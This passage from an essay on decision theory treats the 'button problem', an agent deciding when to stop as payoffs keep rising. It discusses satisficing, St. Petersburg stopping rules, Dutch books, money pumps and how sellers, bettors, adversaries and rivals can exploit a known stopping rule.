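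Peter van Inwagen describes a mirror image of the button problem. He suggests that God must permit some evil for other purposes, but that a smaller amount would always have served those purposes equally well. God therefore has to draw an arbitrary line. Van Inwagen compares this to a limited supply of medicine for a thousand sick children. If someone divides it equally, every dose is too small and all the children die, so some have to go without.

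Many critics accept that God could draw such a line but argue that the world contains far more evil than any reasonable line would allow. So some choices can be criticized even if the line is arbitrary. On the linear curve, we can't say exactly which step is good enough, but we can object to an agent that presses at step 1.

Kraay also argues that the usual defences of satisficing don't apply to God. Simon's defence is for people with limited knowledge and computing power, and Slote's depends on moderation. It would be odd to praise God as moderate for creating a much worse world when a better one would have required no sacrifice. A patient maximizer that knows its payoff curve and loses nothing by waiting can't use these defences either.

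Kraay's final objection is that even if settling for less is permissible, someone else could do better than is required, so the one who settles can be surpassed. This matters a great deal for God but much less for the agent at the button, which can act permissibly even if a better agent is possible. The objection does count against any claim that the agent is perfectly rational.

### The number-choosing game

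casebash (2016), in *The Number Choosing Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes that claim the target. A player names any finite number and receives that much utility. Naming a long number costs nothing, because the game compensates the player for the time and effort. Whatever number a player names, another could have named a larger one and done better, so casebash concludes that no perfectly rational agent can exist. The same holds if the player has to name a number below 100. These two versions match the linear and bounded curves.

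Some readers tried to avoid the problem by saying that nobody could use so much utility, or that the extra effort wouldn't be worth it. Another reader, Richard Kennaway, explained that utility measures how much people value an outcome and isn't a resource they spend. So a higher number describes a better outcome by definition.

Much of the disagreement was about the word "perfect". casebash used it to mean an agent more rational than any other. By that definition, two agents that always took the best option would both fail, since neither would be more rational than the other. casebash accepted a reader's correction to "at least as rational as any other agent". The argument still works with that change, provided that an agent that would collect more is always more rational. Another reader, gjm, rejected the definition because one choice can be more rational than another even when none is most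 rational.

A reader, Vaniver, compared the game with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest value of a quantity under given constraints. A program for such problems can find that no solution exists, that there is a best one, or that the quantity can grow without limit. Vaniver thought a rational agent should likewise mark the problem as unsolvable and move on. Another reader pointed out that the agent would still have to name a number.

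One reader defended never stopping. The reader argued that the game has no end, so an agent that is still speaking has not lost and can always stop with a higher number than anyone who stopped earlier. But the rules reward only agents that stop, so, as a reader called Slider replied, an agent that never stops gets nothing, which is less than it would get by naming a two-digit number.

### Random stopping with an infinite average

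On the linear curve, a patient maximizer can use a random rule whose expected payoff is infinite. The agent tosses a fair coin at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, and presses the first time the coin lands heads. This carries out the lottery described earlier. We can call it a St. Petersburg rule, after a gamble in which the prize doubles until the coin ends the game. No plan has a higher expected payoff, so the agent seems able to answer anyone who says it could have done better.

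But better rules are easy to find.

| Rule | First heads on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 10 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press at the first heads | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 | infinite |
| Press one step after the first heads | 3 | 5 | 9 | 1,025 | infinite |
| Press at twice the step of the first heads | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2,048 | infinite |
| Ignore the coin and press at step 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

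The second and third rules pay more than the first however the coin lands, although all three have the same infinite expected payoff. Each can be improved in the same way, so the agent has no best lottery to choose. The last rule has a finite expected payoff, but it pays more than the St. Petersburg rule with probability 511/512.

The agent also has a strong motive to abandon the rule when the coin lands heads. If that happens at step 8, pressing yields 8, while continuing to toss has an infinite expected payoff. An agent that compares these values will ignore the coin then and at every later toss, so it will never press. The rule works only for an agent that can bind itself or keep to a plan.

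Some apparent improvements to such lotteries are illusions. In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Bill Gates holds ticket A, whose prize in dollars is a power of two and has infinite expected value. For one cent, he can swap it for ticket B. If A is worth $1, B is worth $2. For any other value of A, B is worth twice as much with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, so on average B is worth 8/7 of A's value. Since B looks better whatever A is worth, he swaps. But A is related to B in the same way, so he pays another cent to swap back and ends up with his original ticket and two cents less.

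Pressing one step later is a real improvement, not an illusion of this kind. It adds exactly 1 to the payoff however the coin lands, and an agent that repeats the change never returns to its original rule.

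## Predicting and exploiting a known stopping rule

Anyone who knows an agent's stopping rule, tolerance and payoff curve can calculate when it will press the button. If the agent presses at the first step whose payoff is within 0.01 of the supremum, a seller or rival can work out that it will press at step 7 on the bounded curve. They can use this against the agent, but an agent that never stops is usually easier to exploit.

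### How precise the prediction is

An observer often knows the tolerance only roughly. The next table shows how much this matters when the observer knows only that it lies between 0.005 and 0.01. The last column is for an agent that has no tolerance but pays a charge for each step, and the observer knows this charge just as roughly.

| Payoff for pressing at step t | Tolerance between 0.005 and 0.01 | Charge between 0.005 and 0.01 |
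|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2^(−t), the bounded curve | step 7 or 8 | step 6 or 7 |
| 1 − 1/(t + 1) | steps 99 to 199 | steps 9 to 13 |
| 1 − 1/ln(t + e) | about 2.7 × 10^43 to 7.2 × 10^86 | steps 11 to 19 |

For an agent with a tolerance, the prediction is almost exact on the bounded curve but useless on the logarithmic one. An agent that pays a charge is much easier to predict on the slower curves.

On the bounded curve, an observer can infer an agent's tolerance to within a factor of two from a single press. If an agent using the first-entry rule pressed at step 7, its tolerance was at least 1/128 and less than 1/64. The observer can then predict that it will press at step 7 again on the same curve. On the logarithmic curve, an agent with a tolerance in that range could press anywhere from about step 6 × 10^27 to about step 4 × 10^55.

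If an agent has an aspiration level, a small error about the payoff curve can matter more than an error about the stopping rule, because the agent never presses if the payoffs stay just below that level.

### Watching an agent wait

An observer who doesn't know the rule can't tell from watching the agent wait whether it will ever press. Before step 7, agents that will press at step 7, at step 8,000, or never all behave identically. If the agent uses the first-entry rule on the bounded curve, each deferral shows only that its tolerance is smaller than the current shortfall.

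Waiting can still be evidence that the agent will never press. Suppose an observer initially thinks the agent is equally likely to press at some point or to wait forever, and that if it does press, the chance of this happening after step n is 1/(n + 1). Once the agent has passed step n without pressing, the probability that it will wait forever is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 90 per cent after step 8 and 99 per cent after step 98, but it never reaches 100 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the initial beliefs. An observer who expected any press to come at around step one million would have learned almost nothing by step 98.

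In simple cases, an observer can tell whether the agent will ever press by reading its program. For instance, an agent with k memory states and no randomness will never press once it has waited for k steps without seeing anything change. No test works for every program, because such a test would solve the halting problem. An observer could run a copy of the program at high speed, and any press would eventually show up in the copy. But while the copy keeps waiting, the observer doesn't know whether it will press later.

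An agent that wants others to rely on it needs a stopping rule simple enough for them to check, such as stopping when a counter reaches 7. But anyone who wants to exploit the agent can check the rule too.

### Selling delay

A seller can profit from the agent's willingness to wait by charging a fee for each wait. If the fee is half of what each wait adds on the bounded curve, every wait still looks worthwhile. An agent that waits forever never presses, pays 0.5 in total fees, and ends up with −0.5. An agent that presses at step 7 collects about 0.992, pays about 0.496 in fees, and keeps about 0.496.

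The agent could also take future fees into account when it applies its tolerance. Waiting then has less to offer, so it presses earlier.

| Seller's share of each gain | Endless waiter ends with | Agent that presses at step 7 ends with | Agent that counts fees, with a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | −0.5 | 0.496 | presses at step 6, keeps 0.492 |
| 90 per cent | −0.9 | 0.099 | presses at step 4, keeps 0.094 |
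| 99 per cent | −0.99 | 0.010 | presses at step 0, gets 0 |

A seller who knows the tolerance of the agent in the last column can choose the most profitable share. At 99 per cent, the agent presses at once and the seller earns nothing. The best share is just under 92 per cent, at which the agent still waits until step 4 and pays the seller about 0.86. The agent keeps only about 0.075, but loses nothing overall.

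A seller who breaks promises can make even this agent lose. At step 0, the seller asks for 0.9 and promises that all later waits will be free. The agent could then get arbitrarily close to 1, so it expects to gain almost 0.1 and pays. At step 1, the seller breaks the promise, asks for 90 per cent of the remaining gap, and makes the same promise again. The agent cannot recover what it has paid, and the new offer also looks worthwhile. By the time it presses at step 4, it has paid about 1.69 for a payoff of 0.94. It could protect itself by assuming that any fee will recur, but it would then turn down some honest offers.

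Fees can do more damage on the linear curve. With a fee of 0.5 per wait, the endless waiter's losses grow without limit, while an agent that presses when the payoff reaches 1,000 pays 500 and keeps 500. But if that agent's rule ignores fees, the seller can charge 2 per wait and leave it 1,000 worse off. Requiring 1,000 after fees prevents this loss but makes the agent wait longer when fees are high. At 0.999 per wait, it needs a million steps to net 1,000 and pays 999,000 in fees.

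The seller could also charge once, at the start. In a puzzle by Arntzenius and colleagues, the Bank of Russia asks Donald for a million dollars in return for infinitely many offers, all made within an hour. Each offer gives him ten numbered roubles if he burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. His pile grows by nine roubles each time, so he expects to recover his million. But he burns rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on, until he has burned every rouble by the end of the hour.

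Donald would have kept 9n roubles if he had stopped after n offers. As in "Trumped", his mistake was to ignore how many later offers he would accept. In the button case, an agent that takes the opportunity to press at its promised value would pay almost 1 for it, even if it will never press. An agent that knows it will press at step 7 should pay no more than 0.992.

### McGee's bets

Someone can use bets to exploit an agent even if nobody charges it for waiting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Vann McGee's *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999) constructs one against agents whose utility has no upper limit. In the version by Arntzenius and colleagues, Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill Gates an endless list of bets on when that happens. Bill values each dollar equally, however many he has.

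| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if the first tails is on toss 2 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if the first tails is on toss 3 | $45 if it is on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

In all other cases, a bet is void. Every bet has a positive expected gain, so Bill takes them all. But if the first tails comes on toss 3, he wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4. Wherever the first tails comes, he wins one bet and loses one dollar more on the next. If the coin never lands tails, he loses $1 on bet 1. Bill therefore loses $1 in every case, so Ivan can ask for his dollar without tossing the coin.

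If Bill takes only the first n bets, his expected gain is 1.5 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... + 2^(−n), which equals 2 − 2^(−n). From the first bet on, this is the bounded curve raised by 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, he stops after seven bets.

| Bets taken | Chance of losing $1 | Possible win | Chance of that win | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $3 | 1/2 | $1.50 |
| 2 | 50 per cent | $9 | 1/4 | $1.75 |
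| 3 | 75 per cent | $21 | 1/8 | $1.875 |
| 7 | 98.4 per cent | $381 | 1/128 | $1.992 |
| 20 | 99.9998 per cent | $3,145,725 | about 1 in a million | just under $2 |
| all | 100 per cent | none | 0 | −$1 |

Stopping after seven bets avoids the certain loss, but Bill still loses $1 about 98 per cent of the time. If he took only the first bet, he would have an expected gain of $1.50 and practically no risk. The other six bets raise his expected gain by only $0.49 and make a loss almost certain. In this case, a large tolerance protects Bill much better than a small one, but it lowers his expected gain, which is all that a maximizer of expected value cares about.

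Ivan doesn't benefit from knowing that Bill will stop after seven bets. He would lose almost $2 on average, so unless he is content with a very probable gain of $1, he should withdraw the offer. Changing the order of the bets wouldn't help him either, because Bill's expected gain from any finite set of them is positive.

McGee's own bets are closer to the linear curve. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, describes a version in which each bet has an expected gain of 1, so the first n bets have an expected gain of n, but taking all of them still guarantees a loss of 1. The supremum is infinite, so a tolerance doesn't make the agent stop. An aspiration level does, but an agent that wants an expected gain of 20 has to take twenty bets. It then has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning 22 million and otherwise loses 1.

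Taking only some of the bets can also leave an agent without a well-defined expected value. If Bill takes every odd-numbered bet, he wins $3 if the first tails is on toss 1, loses $10 if it is on toss 2, wins $21 if it is on toss 3, and so on. Weighted by their probabilities, these amounts are 1.5, −2.5, 2.625, −2.875, and so on. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that the sum of these terms doesn't converge, even though each bet is favourable. They don't think decision theory has to say how such a set of bets compares with other sets.

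### Whether a sure loss shows irrationality

Philosophers often use guaranteed losses to show that someone's preferences are irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This person trades A for C and C for B, then pays a small sum to get A back, ending up with the original item and less money. Gustafsson uses such arguments to defend each axiom of expected utility theory.

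The button agent's preferences contain no such cycle. It prefers later pressing times to earlier ones, and prefers pressing at any step after step 0 to never pressing. If the seller takes half of each gain, the agent ends up better off if it waits any finite number of times and then presses, and it loses only if it never stops buying.

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Dutch books have no force when they need infinitely many bets. A Dutch book is meant to expose a conflict in an agent's judgments. An agent who finds each bet favourable is supposedly committed to finding the whole set favourable, but can also see that the set guarantees a loss. They reject that commitment for infinite sets because it fails even in Satan's Apple, where nothing is random.

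They also show that the puzzle doesn't depend on one person having unbounded utility for money. If infinitely many people each take one of Ivan's bets, every person has a favourable bet, yet Ivan is certain to gain a dollar from the group. He could also divide each bet among many people so that nobody risks more than a dollar. People with bounded utility could then find the bets attractive, and no individual could prevent the group's loss by stopping earlier.

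McGee thought that an agent with unbounded utility who can face infinitely many bets has "no rational plan of action". In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky replies that the agent should take some finite number of bets. He compares the problem to an offer to pay you any whole number of dollars you name, as in the number-choosing game.

Yudkowsky adds that an upper limit on utility doesn't solve the problem. Even if you placed no value on anything above $1, someone could offer you $0.50 today, then let you exchange it for $0.75 tomorrow, for $0.875 the day after, and so on. This is the button problem with bounded utility. A reader, Neel Krishnaswami, objected that McGee wanted the limit for a narrower purpose, to ensure that the expected value of all the bets together equals the sum of their separate expected values, so that an agent can safely judge them one at a time.

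Lopez-Wild shows that such bets are safe if the running total of wins and losses stays within a fixed limit. The average of the running total then approaches the average result of the whole series, so infinitely many favourable bets can't add up to a sure loss for an agent with standard probabilities. McGee's bets violate this condition because the possible wins grow without limit. Lopez-Wild thinks the condition is realistic, since any real betting involves a finite amount of money.

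Krishnaswami and Yudkowsky were therefore each partly right. A limit on payoffs blocks McGee's bets, but it doesn't protect an agent that waits forever from the seller on the bounded curve, where every payoff is below 1. The button falls outside Lopez-Wild's result because the agent doesn't accumulate winnings as it waits. It holds only the right to press, which is worth nothing if it never presses.

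Kowalczyk (2021), in *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, is more favourable to money-pump arguments with infinitely many trades. He thinks that in an important range of cases they support a principle called transfinite transitivity. In one form of the principle, if each option in an endless series is better than the one before, and the series comes ever closer to some final option, then the final option is better than the first. Bartha and colleagues, who named the principle, had instead used such examples to question money-pump arguments.

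The button seems to be a counterexample to this principle. The later the agent plans to press, the better the plan is and the longer it matches the plan never to press. But never pressing is worse than pressing at step 1. A defender could deny that these plans come closer to never pressing, since each ends in a press. Kowalczyk accepts that the appeal of the principle depends on how we measure closeness.

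In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) don't think it is especially blameworthy to choose a plan that is certain to do worse than another if, as with McGee's bets, this is true of every available plan. They are more critical of someone who passes up a plan that is certain to do better and that no other plan is certain to beat.

In their example, Lin owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg gamble, which she values more than any finite sum. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket to another gamble of the same kind and add $100. She spends $50 travelling to make the exchange, but on arrival she learns that the other ticket turned out to be worth only $16. Her own ticket is still undecided, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. Any other result would also have been finite, so she would have kept her ticket in every case, and staying at home would certainly have been better.

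Foresight doesn't fully solve Lin's problem. In a variant by Russell and Isaacs, the other person is coming to tell her the result of her own gamble, and she can pay $50 to prevent the visit. She knows that any result will disappoint her and that she would then trade her ticket and $100 for the other one. She pays the $50, although she would certainly do better by refusing to pay and then keeping her ticket.

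Arntzenius and colleagues would say that an agent in this kind of situation suffers because it can't control its later choices, not because it is irrational. Russell and Isaacs answer that the same excuse would apply to finite series of choices, where most decision theorists don't accept it. They conclude that something is wrong with preferences like Lin's.

Under their test, pressing the button at step 7 is excusable because every pressing time is worse than some later one. But every plan that beats never pressing also has a better alternative, so the test doesn't explain why never pressing is so much worse, and the agent still has to compare the payoffs.

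An agent that uses the St. Petersburg rule on the linear curve has a problem much like Lin's. Whatever step it gets from tossing the coin in advance, it would rather toss again, so a seller can charge it 100 for each new series of tosses. After ten new series, it has paid 1,000, and half the time the latest result is to press at step 2. The agent can avoid this by keeping to the result of its first series. Russell and Isaacs see this kind of resolve as giving up, because the agent would follow decision theory in only one special decision.

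### Raising the supremum

An adversary who controls the payoff curve can keep an agent waiting without taking anything from it. Suppose an agent presses as soon as the payoff is at least 99 per cent of the supremum. On the bounded curve, it is about to press at step 7, but the adversary changes the later payoffs so that they rise towards 2. The agent now waits for a payoff of 1.98. Just before it presses, the adversary raises the supremum to 4, and then keeps doubling it in the same way, so the agent never presses and the adversary never has to provide a payoff.

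The adversary can keep the agent from ever pressing even with limited resources. It can let the payoffs rise towards 1.98, with none ever exceeding 2, while always keeping the supremum slightly more than 1/0.99 times the current payoff. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 has the same weakness. An agent that foresaw the whole series would know that it could never get more than 1.98 and would press once the payoff was close enough to that.

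An agent with a fixed level of 0.99 presses at step 7 no matter how much more the adversary offers for later steps. This protects the agent from false offers, but if the offer is genuine, it may accept 0.992 when it could soon have had 1,000. The adversary can also make the agent wait forever by keeping the payoff just below 0.99.

The adversary can also exploit a combination of the two rules. An agent might press as soon as the payoff reaches 0.99 or is within 1 per cent of the supremum. The adversary can then let the payoffs rise towards 0.98 and keep the supremum about 2 per cent above the current payoff, so neither condition is ever met.

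If the agent keeps to a deadline, it will press whatever the adversary does to the payoffs. An agent that presses at step 100 at the latest would get almost 1 on the bounded curve and 0.99 on the curve 1 − 1/(t + 1), but only about 0.78 on the logarithmic curve. An adversary that knows the deadline can keep the payoffs near zero through step 100, so that the agent gets almost nothing when it presses.

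### Waiting contests

An agent that has to wait longer than a rival is at a serious disadvantage if the rival knows when it will press. Suppose two agents have buttons on the bounded curve, but only the one that presses later gets its payoff. If one agent will press at step 7, its rival can press at step 8 and collect 0.996. Changing to step 9 doesn't help if the rival knows about the change, because it can then press at step 10.

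If waiting has no penalty, pressing at random doesn't prevent the rival from winning, even though it makes the exact step unpredictable. If the agent presses with probability 1/99 at every step, as in the earlier plan without a clock, a rival that presses at about step 455 will win 99 per cent of the time. A rival that can see the agent's button can wait until the agent has pressed.

Randomizing helps when waiting is costly. For example, two players might compete for a prize of 1, with each player either quitting or paying 0.01 to stay at each step. If only one quits, the other gets the prize. If both quit at once, nobody gets it. An agent known to quit at step 7 pays 0.06 over the first six steps and gets nothing, while its rival pays 0.07 to stay through step 7 and takes the prize.

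If the agent quits with probability 0.01 at every step, staying one more step reduces the rival's payoff by 0.01 and gives the rival a 1 per cent chance of winning 1. The rival therefore gains nothing on average, however long it stays. Randomness helped the player hiding behind a bush for a similar reason, since the opponent had only one snowball and couldn't risk throwing it at the wrong time.

This defence doesn't make the contest profitable. If both players quit with probability 0.01 at each step, their average gain is zero, because they spend as much on staying as they win in prizes.

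A more stubborn agent can do better if its rival knows how stubborn it is. If the agent quits with probability 0.005 at each step, the rival loses 0.005 on average by staying for another step, so it should quit at once. The rival should also quit at once if the agent never quits. An agent that cannot stop therefore wins this contest after losing 0.01, although it gets nothing at the button. But if neither player can stop, both lose 0.01 at every step forever.

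The rival also has to know in advance that the agent is stubborn. It can't tell by watching whether the agent will never quit or will quit at step 1,000, and by the time it found out, it would have spent about ten times what the prize is worth.
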